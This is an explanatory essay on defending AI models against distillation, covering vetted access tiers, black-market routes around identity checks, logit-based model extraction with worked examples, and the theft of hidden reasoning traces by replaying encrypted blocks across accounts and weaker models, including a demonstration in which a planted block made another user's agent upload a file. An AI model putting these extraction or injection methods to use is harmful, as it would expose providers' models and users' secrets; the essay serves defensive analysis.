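OpenAI started planning access tiers before it had a model that it thought required them. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the score of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and says the company would soon introduce vetted access for defenders. The programme opened in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak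 Access and has a Blue and a Red tier.

For individuals, OpenAI's eligibility page covers their subscription plan, identity check, account security settings and hardware security keys. A hardware key is a small device needed to log in, so a member who wants to sell or lend the account has to hand over more than a password. Passing the identity check does not guarantee admission, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to others' security.

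Both companies built these tiers to prevent misuse, and the tiers protect only the capabilities they withhold from general customers against copying. A distiller who wants Claude's skill at programming or legal reasoning does not need Mythos, because Fable, which Moonshot allegedly copied, has the same underlying model and is available to any paying customer in a supported country. To use tiers against distillation in general, Anthropic would have to limit the skills most of its customers are paying for to vetted customers.

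### How distillers get past the checks

Distillers can buy most of what they need from specialists. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms that acquire accounts at scale, brokers who create false credentials, and resellers who sell other people's unused quotas. Accounts made in bulk tend to look alike, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists similar registration and payment details among the signs that the three agencies describe.

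Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that Chinese sellers now offer synthetic documents and the services of stand-in account holders to get around Anthropic's identity check. According to Tom's Hardware, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that the trade recruits people in lower-income countries to complete the check in person. In a similar, earlier black market around Worldcoin, which identifies people by their irises, scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

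Anthropic's check must be some obstacle, because distillers would not otherwise recruit stand-ins to pass it, but it may not be an expensive one. If a stand-in costs $30 and the account lasts for 670 exchanges, the February average, the false identity adds about 4.5 cents to each exchange. A 10,000-token answer from Fable 5.2 costs 40 cents at the list price, so on these rough assumptions the check raises the distiller's bill by about a tenth. The cost would rise if a banned person could never verify again, because the distiller would keep needing new people, but someone would have to keep a record of faces or documents after the account had closed.

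Shared subscriptions are a cheaper way to get access because the fee is flat, so each answer costs less the more a team uses the subscription. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. SecureWorld's summary singles out StepFun, which allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work evenly among them. An identity check does little to prevent this if the account holders are real employees who can pass it.

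The agencies call the proxy services that resell American models in China "transfer stations". *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. CNAS found that one reseller of Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Estimates of the network's size vary, but even the lower of two figures in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) is more than 10,800 servers.

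Blocking these servers is difficult because many of them sit in commercial data centres that also carry legitimate business traffic. A transfer station also mixes a distiller's requests with requests from people who want help with code or translation. The provider can still read every prompt but can't easily tell which ones belong together.

A distiller that buys from a transfer station also can't be sure which model it is getting. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 proxy services and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. According to Tom's Hardware, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's official version scored nearly 84%. A distiller that trains on such answers may be copying a much weaker model than the one it paid for.

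Legal businesses can also hide the customer. OpenRouter and similar companies, which CNAS calls commercial token mixers, let software developers reach many models through one connection. They pass on requests under their own credentials and from their own network addresses, so the model's provider sees OpenRouter instead of the customer. The agencies say that these aggregators automatically remove users' identifying details. The aggregator may know who the customer is, but CNAS points out that it has no obligation to tell anyone and earns money on every request.

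Large cloud companies create a similar problem, but for a better reason. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies that made the models. Businesses value that promise, but it may prevent Anthropic from seeing a campaign against its own model. Anthropic's cyber programme partly addresses this by requiring cloud customers to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. Most Bedrock customers can't join yet, because Bedrock does not support the human review of automated warnings that the programme normally requires.

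### Checks at launch and checks added later

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, nobody outside the earlier preview relied on its unrestricted abilities, so the company could choose its customers one by one. It has since widened access as it worked out what evidence to ask for. If it had released the model to everyone in June and introduced vetting in October, distillers and attackers would have had four months of unvetted access, and thousands of honest security teams would then have lost a tool in the middle of their work.

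The identity check on ordinary Claude accounts was harder to introduce because the service already had open sign-up. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic applied the check only to selected users and "for a few use cases", which the company did not specify. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Accounts opened before the check was introduced remain unverified if they never trigger it. To close this gap, a provider would have to re-examine its existing customers and accept that some honest ones would leave.

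OpenAI's programme shows that adding checks to existing accounts can go more smoothly when the checks come with a new privilege. OpenAI attached its requirements to capabilities that ordinary accounts did not have. When it later made hardware-backed login compulsory for members of the programme, those who did not comply went back to standard access and could still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update. A provider can therefore wait to vet users for a special capability until shortly before releasing it. But identity checks for access to ordinary answers, which are mostly what distillers collect, were best introduced before the first customer signed up.

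### What the checks cost honest users

A security team that needs the Red Team tier during an attack on its network may wait more than two weeks for a decision, and if refused, it must wait another seven days to reapply. Independent researchers can't enter that tier because Anthropic admits only organisations. Applicants also don't always learn why they were refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes passing Persona's identity check but being turned down by OpenAI, whose support staff said they could neither explain the decision nor escalate it. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same user immediately. This is one complaint, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the refusal, but a system that relies on undisclosed signals will produce more complaints like it.

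Exclusion by country affects far more people. Most of those excluded have no plan to train a rival model, and some turn to transfer stations because they have no lawful way to buy access. They risk getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Their prompts may also pass over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, which a House committee found carrying the traffic of two major operators. The exclusion also hurts the providers, because these customers' fees keep the transfer stations in business and their requests make distillers' requests harder to detect.

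Identity checks also end anonymous use, which matters to someone asking about an illness or an abusive employer. Anthropic says Persona holds the documents and selfies and may use them only to verify identity and prevent fraud. Members of the cyber programme must normally also let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman propose a lightweight identity check, particularly for API customers with high volumes or enterprise accounts. Most people would not have to complete the check, and running a few very busy accounts would become more expensive. But the provider would have to set the threshold low, because a distiller with 24,000 accounts can keep the usage of each one looking fairly ordinary.

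## Limiting the numerical detail in responses

A provider can limit what every account receives, even if it cannot tell which accounts are being used to distill its model. It has to send the text of an answer, but it can withhold the numerical scores the model gave to possible tokens. Many APIs have returned some of these scores because developers find them useful. The scores also make a model easier to copy, because each one gives information about the weights that produced it.

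### Solving a classifier as a set of equations

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and are much simpler than language models. Amazon, Google and others hosted such models and charged for each prediction. A common type, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

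Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, an income score x₁ and a debt score x₂, to estimate the probability p that an applicant will repay:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

A copyist knows this form but not the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b. Taking ln(p / (1 − p)) reverses the last step and gives back the total inside the brackets, so every reported probability becomes a simple equation. Three queries are enough:

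| Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Reported p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4 |

The solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and b = −1. The copyist can now work out any applicant's result without paying the lender. For example, an applicant with an income score of 2 and a debt score of 1 gets a total of 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.5.

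A model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries to copy. The logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested needed 41 on average, and they estimated that copying one on Google's platform would cost less than ten cents. They also copied their own income-prediction model on Amazon's service for 15 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. The price does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so copying saves more when the owner has spent more.

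If the lender's API returned only "approve" or "refuse", the same three queries would reveal very little. The copyist would have to search for the point where the decision changes. For an applicant with no debt, that point is an income score of 0.5, and ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth. The result gives the ratio between b and w₁ but not their sizes, because doubling all three numbers would leave every decision unchanged.

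Tramèr and colleagues measured how much limiting numerical detail slows copying. For small neural networks, about 5,400 queries with probabilities produced copies that agreed with the originals more than 99.9% of the time. With labels alone, 20 times as many queries produced about 99.2% agreement. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and with two places the attack still worked far better than one using labels alone.

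### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A language model has too many weights, combined in too complicated a way, to solve for all of them this way. Carlini and colleagues attacked only the last step, which multiplies the hidden state by W to get the logits.

Imagine a tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Three prompts give it the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3):

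| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| never | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

For prompt 2, the logit of "never" is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the three columns of logits. The third column is twice the first minus the second, and a fourth prompt would give another mixture of the same two columns. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns from which all the others can be built. Here it is two, although columns of four numbers could have a rank of four. In general, the stacked logits equal W times the stacked hidden states, so their rank cannot exceed h, the model's width.

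The first two columns of logits can also stand in for W. They equal W multiplied by G, a two-by-two table whose columns are the first two hidden states. The outsider can recover the last layer only as this product and cannot separate W from G, because a model with a scrambled last layer and hidden states unscrambled to match would give identical answers.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The contributions drop sharply after the hth one. The method found the width of five of six open models to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 because the model uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

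The researchers knew of no production API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks the next token. Developers use the bias to encourage or block particular words, but someone copying the model can use it to push four obscure tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. If an obscure token with a bias of 100 has a log-probability 93 higher than that token's, its true logit is 7 lower. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, reveals every logit relative to that of the most likely token.

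Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. The researchers chose not to extract the last layers of the three newer models, to keep the weights secure, and deleted the data they had collected.

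Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they measured the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo as between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the measurement. They thought the model probably used about 7 billion weights at a time, because known models of that width have about that many. The guess of 4,096 is fairly shaky, since the widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and several open models are not powers of two.

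Neither group came close to producing a working copy. The last layer of the open model LLaMA 7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which is about 2% of the model's weights. The layers before it contain non-linear steps, so the argument about rank fails there, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The result mattered because many researchers, including Carlini and colleagues, had assumed that nobody could extract exact weights from a commercial language model.

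### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. A developer could no longer force a model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" by raising the bias on both tokens and also read off the odds in the same request. Developers who needed only one of the two features lost little.

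The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker with access only to the logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this costs about ten times as much as the original attack. Extracting Babbage's last layer would then have cost around $120, which would hardly deter a competitor.

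Finlayson and colleagues found a shortcut that weakens the protection further. Once someone has collected enough complete lists of logits to describe all the lists a model can produce, they need only a few thousand measurements to fill in the other 95,000 or so numbers in each new list. They have to work out that description only once, and anyone who has it can publish it for others to use.

Removing the logit bias would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but thought that removing it could make an API much less useful. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not produce. Users could still block words, but a copyist could not adjust token scores by degrees.

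The owner could also change the model itself. Making the last layer wide enough would remove the limit on rank, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that layer would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than LLaMA 7B has in total. A less demanding method adds random numbers to the hidden state, which makes the model look wider than it is without taking any feature away from customers. Researchers used it to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

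The remaining gap was still useful to researchers more than a year after the restrictions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, and explains how to find any other token's log-probability by trying different biases. Its aim was to reconstruct hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places ahead of a customer's text. They may be the company's trade secrets even though they are not part of the model.

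### What the main APIs return now

OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before answering, do not return log-probabilities. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, this has been the case since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. These models also reject the logit bias, which blocks both versions of the attack.

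Customers can switch reasoning off in some newer models, which partly restores the scores. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several and got the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternative tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. In a later test GPT-5.4 returned 20, but its smaller version still failed. This inconsistency looks more like a fault than a policy. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

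In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. They later worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 but, developers report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, stopped from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason, so it is unclear whether Google was concerned about copying. J_Kvt could still get the scores from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

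Anthropic's API never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on Claude, but the company has tightened other settings. A user in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any custom temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an unrestricted temperature might leak logits. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is seven points below that of the most likely token appears about once for every 1,100 appearances of that token. A temperature of 2 effectively halves the gap, so the token appears about once for every 33, and someone copying the model needs far fewer samples to measure the difference. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

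### What developers lose

*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Google's guide to the feature it later withdrew, shows what the scores are for. In one example, Gemini has to classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It answers "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%. "Positive" gets 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. A developer could accept this result automatically and send a less certain one to a person. Without the scores, the developer could not tell a confident answer from a near tie, because both would read "Neutral".

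Dong also uses the scores to suggest the next word as someone types and to check whether an answer is supported by the documents a model was given. On OpenAI's forum, a developer who had lost access to the scores asked whether they would return and, if not, how else to measure confidence.

As an alternative, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests that researchers who study closed models ask the same question many times and count the answers. For an answer with a probability near one half, 100 repetitions give an estimate that is typically within five percentage points, but getting within a hundredth of a percentage point takes 25 million repetitions. An honest developer can therefore still get a rough confidence score at 100 times the price, while a copyist who needs several accurate decimals for every token cannot realistically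 get them this way. Counting also requires the model to vary its answers, so it works poorly if the provider fixes the temperature at a low value.

Limiting the scores also removes one way for customers to check on the provider. Fine-tuning a model, or storing its weights less precisely to save money, usually changes nearly all the weights, which shifts the scores even when the text looks the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) argues that a single prompt and a single output token may be enough to detect many such changes. Finlayson and colleagues used full lists of scores to tell which version of an open model had produced an output, even when consecutive versions differed only by a little extra training. The same test could expose a company that passes off someone else's open model as its own, although some fine-tuning might defeat it.

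### How much a few scores reveal

Scores can also reveal what was in a request. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They trained simple classifiers to infer other facts about each image from the logits of that word.

In one test, the researchers tried to tell whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. With several hundred logits from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, they were right 92% of the time, against 50% by chance. With only the 20 largest logits, accuracy fell to 58%. Those 20 logits revealed more about the object in the question. The researchers could infer its colour, which some questions mentioned, in 48% of cases, against 12% by chance. The logits for "Yes" and "No" alone revealed almost nothing about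 colour.

This experiment concerns the privacy of the person who sent the image, and its results don't help anyone rebuild the model. It matters most when a company runs a model on private material and shows outsiders only the verdict and its scores. It suggests that the number of scores an API returns makes a large difference, and that a limit of 20 is still too high when the input is sensitive. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose 20 because many commercial APIs expose that number. They give Gemini as an example, but this no longer holds for Gemini 3.

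### Whether to return scores at all

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should leave the leak open, because a competitor who learns a model's width cannot use it to improve its own model, while customers who can detect unannounced changes to a model have more reason to trust the provider. On the evidence from 2024 they have a good case, since nobody has shown a commercial use for a stolen last layer. The argument for secrecy rests partly on possible future attacks and partly on distillation, which takes fewer examples when the teacher's probabilities are visible.

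An API that returned only text from the start, and had no logit bias, would have avoided this dispute. Developers using it would have built their classifiers on repeated sampling or a separate model, but they would have lacked an inexpensive measure of confidence. The restriction would have protected a layer that so far has no known use to someone who steals it.

A new API could reasonably return only text at first, then add the probability of the chosen token, rounded to two decimals, for customers who ask for it. That would be enough to distinguish Dong's 98% from a near tie, and if the API had no logit bias setting, someone trying to copy the model could not choose which token to measure. A provider can add probabilities later without breaking existing software, but Google's decision to remove them stopped a developer's working classifier overnight.

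## Protecting hidden reasoning

A provider that sends only text still has to decide whether to include the reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum counts collecting reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide full traces from customers, but until the summer of 2026 the design they used let outsiders read many of them.

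### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose the model's answer to the law firm lists clauses 9 and 14 as the ones that let a party terminate the contract. The trace might show that the model also checked clause 11 and excluded it because it only suspends the contract. A student model trained on the trace as well as the answer can learn the difference between suspending and terminating and apply it to other contracts, whereas the answer alone doesn't show why clause 11 is missing.

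A trace also suits the way a student learns, by predicting one token at a time. An answer like "clauses 9 and 14" has only a few tokens to predict, and a student that can't do the analysis will mostly memorise them. A trace breaks the analysis into hundreds of small steps, each following fairly naturally from the ones before.

Even a reconstructed reasoning trace helps someone train a copy of a model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to turn its answers and reasoning summaries into full-length reasoning. A student model trained on the result solved 76.0% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 68.4% when trained only on the answers.

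OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, compares real traces with summaries as training data. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a teacher model in the class of OpenAI's Astra models worked through programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model then learned from the full traces, and another learned from the summaries that customers see. Both later received light reinforcement learning. The tests measure hacking skill, and one of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

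| Test and stage of training | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting with the highest token limit, which allowed each student about 520,000 tokens of reasoning by OpenAI's weighted count. With only about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the one trained on full traces 13.6%. A likely explanation is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps little when it has to stop early.

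Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical about summaries as a defence. They had a weak model expand a teacher's summaries and answers into full-length reasoning, trained a small student model on it, and then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. The student improved about as much as one trained on the teacher's real reasoning. They found that summaries from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models could also be used this way.

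Their explanation, much like CNAS's flywheel, is that even a rough trace leads the student model to some correct solutions, which reinforcement learning can then make common.

OpenAI's results seem to contradict this, because its gap on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI trained its student on the summaries without expanding them first, and the later training was light. Javaheri and colleagues used students with at most 3 billion weights for this kind of training and tested them on mathematics, so their result may not carry over to long security tasks. Hiding traces probably makes distillation harder, but a distiller willing to do extra work may lose less than the roughly 10 points that OpenAI and Anthropic measured.

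### Why customers hold the encrypted trace

A model often has to reuse its earlier reasoning. Halfway through the contract, for instance, it may call the law firm's software to fetch an amendment, and it should resume its analysis when the amendment arrives. But many APIs are stateless, meaning the provider keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time.

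A readable trace would reveal what the provider wants to hide, so the provider encrypts it and sends it to the firm as a block of random-looking characters, with a readable summary. The firm's software stores the block and sends it back with the amendment, and the provider decrypts it for the model. This saves the provider a lot of storage and suits customers who don't want it to keep their data. It also lets a customer switch models partway through a conversation without losing the reasoning.

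The providers have not published the details of their encryption, but the blocks look like a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P is the trace and K is a secret key that only the provider has. N is a random value used once, which makes identical content look different each time it is encrypted, as the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo explains. A is the associated data, such as the name of the model, which stays readable. The method produces C, the encrypted trace, and T, a tag that depends on everything else. When a block comes back, the provider checks the tag against the rest of the block and rejects it if they don't match.

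Someone without the key can't read the trace or change it without being detected. But the authentication tag doesn't tie the block to a user or conversation unless the provider includes those details in the associated data. Without them, the block still passes verification if a different user sends it back a month later.

### How outsiders could read the blocks

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published at the end of May, the cryptographer Green (2026) reported testing how OpenAI and Anthropic handle blocks of encrypted reasoning. Both companies rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in a new conversation, even from a different account. OpenAI also accepted them for a different model. Green concluded that each company was probably encrypting every customer's reasoning with one global key.

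In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one conversation, and the same number came up unprompted in a new conversation after Green sent the reasoning block from another account. But Green couldn't extract secrets reliably, because a model told to keep something hidden mostly did so, even in the new conversation.

Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and Green's scripts reached OpenAI too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine on the evidence available, but still recommended fixing weaknesses before they cause visible problems.

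Stealing traces on a large scale also required a model that would reveal a block's contents. Providers train their strongest models to refuse such requests and add other safeguards, but their cheaper models are often less protected. Because blocks worked across models, an attacker could extract a strong model's reasoning by passing its blocks to the least protected model that accepted them.

OpenAI first saw people exploiting the gap on 1 July, about a month after Green's post. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, the two busiest days, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. That is only about four requests per user, so no reasonable quota would have caught them. These requests were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. By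 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, says the operators got the model to reproduce the hidden reasoning, and stresses that nobody broke the company's encryption or got into a database. OpenAI called the method novel, but Green had already shown publicly that blocks could move between conversations and accounts. Nobody has established whether the operators had read Green's post.

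OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it is not sure that all the activity was connected. It gave Johnson no evidence for the attribution, citing security reasons.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that the gap affected all three companies. In early July, they had tested which models accepted blocks from which others. Each Gemini model in the test accepted blocks from all the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all earlier generations. Anthropic's models also accepted each other's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 accepted. This exception suggests that the providers chose broad compatibility and could have restricted it.

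The researchers did not have the original traces, so they compared the lengths of the recovered traces with the token counts the providers had billed for. On 120 programming problems, most of the lengths closely matched. They estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720 at the prices of the time, on top of the cost of generating them. All three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the method no longer worked.

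Panfilov and colleagues also used the recovered traces to test Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot allegedly trained on Claude's answers. They gave K3 the first 1% of a trace from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. On 29 of 30 exam questions, K3's answer shared more wording with Claude's when it was given this start than when it wasn't. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. Training on Claude's reasoning could produce this effect, but the researchers say the test can't prove that K3 was trained this way. The test is also weak support for OpenAI's attribution, since it used Claude's reasoning and not OpenAI's.

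### Private data in published logs

People other than distillers could also exploit the gap. Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' sessions so that others can repeat the work, and many of these logs contain encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks.

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but these were spread across 328 sessions, nearly 5% of the total. Excluding test sessions with invented people, the researchers found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other things. They deleted the secrets after counting them.

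In the genuine sessions, 64 of the 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from information the model had stored about the user, and others from text the user had removed before publishing. Asking the model to clean up a log could itself cause a leak, because the model would list the passwords it needed to remove in its hidden reasoning. The user then published a log that looked clean but still contained the passwords in a block the user could not read.

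A published log could also be valuable to a distiller, because someone else had already paid to generate the reasoning. The distiller needed only a cheap model to read it, so a provider monitoring its best model for suspicious requests might have detected nothing.

The encryption also gave attackers a place to hide instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers planted a block that made another user's agent upload a file to an outside server. Nothing in the visible text would have alerted that user or a program monitoring the conversation.

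### Repairing the design

A provider can store the reasoning traces itself instead of sending them to customers in encrypted form. The customer receives only a random identifier, which the provider uses to find the trace when the conversation continues. Nobody can then copy an encrypted trace in transit or from the customer, but the provider has to store a huge number of traces and can't offer this option to customers who require that it keep none of their data. Alternatively, the provider could delete each trace as soon as the model has answered. This leaves nothing to steal later, but the model may have to repeat some of its analysis on the next turn.

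Binding keeps the design stateless and ties each block to its origin. In the simplest version, the provider adds the customer's account to the associated data and refuses the block if it arrives from any other account. This would have protected the passwords in the published logs, but it does little against distillers, who can send blocks back from the same accounts that generated them.

To stop them, the provider also has to tie a block to its conversation. Panfilov and colleagues propose doing this with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. Leaving out some random values added for security, the fingerprint in each block is:

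fₙ₊₁ = H(user, session, H(rₙ))

Here rₙ is the reasoning in the previous block. If someone moves block 4 into a new conversation, the reasoning before it is different, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. A distiller could still replay a conversation, but only in full and in order.

Strict binding is awkward because honest developers also change conversations. They shorten old messages to save money, start two versions from the same point, or hand easy steps to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only that the remaining blocks be in the right order, so that developers can remove old ones.

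OpenAI chose a stricter rule for GPT-6.2, which ties the reasoning to the messages before it. If anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic made a similar change for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but according to 许, the ban on editing earlier context applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also made each reasoning trace readable only for the organisation that requested it.

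To protect reasoning blocks already in published logs, a provider has to retire the old key and refuse anything encrypted with it, because new rules cover only new blocks. Customers would also lose the reasoning in sessions they paused before the change, so Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers who can prove a session is theirs can have its blocks reissued.

A provider also has to apply the rules to every feature that handles reasoning traces, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. In October, Becker's *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (2026) reported another leak of OpenAI's reasoning, through the feature that condenses long conversations.

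Storage and binding don't stop a user from extracting a model's reasoning by asking for it in the conversation it belongs to. The model has to process the trace to use it, so there may always be some request that makes it repeat the trace. Providers can only make this less likely. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that have worked, so that they refuse similar requests but still explain their answers to ordinary users.

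OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for extraction attempts in requests and leaked reasoning in responses. The check on responses covers the values a model passes to outside tools. For example, when the law firm's model requests an amendment from the firm's software, the request could reveal the model's reasoning even if the final answer doesn't.

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even at that low rate, a company sending a million requests a month could lose several hundred. It would also pay for them, because Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for wrongly blocked requests, which makes it hard to judge how much its protection affects honest users.

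### How well the repairs work

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. The models had access only to what an outside customer would see, and they adjusted their approach based on the responses they received. Against GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at its launch in September, they extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts on average, and from the current request in 22.9%. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, those rates were 0.2% and 0.9%, respectively.

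GPT-6 Astra's result is surprisingly poor for a model released after OpenAI stopped the July campaign. By then the method that Panfilov and colleagues had used no longer worked either, but blocking it had evidently left many others open.

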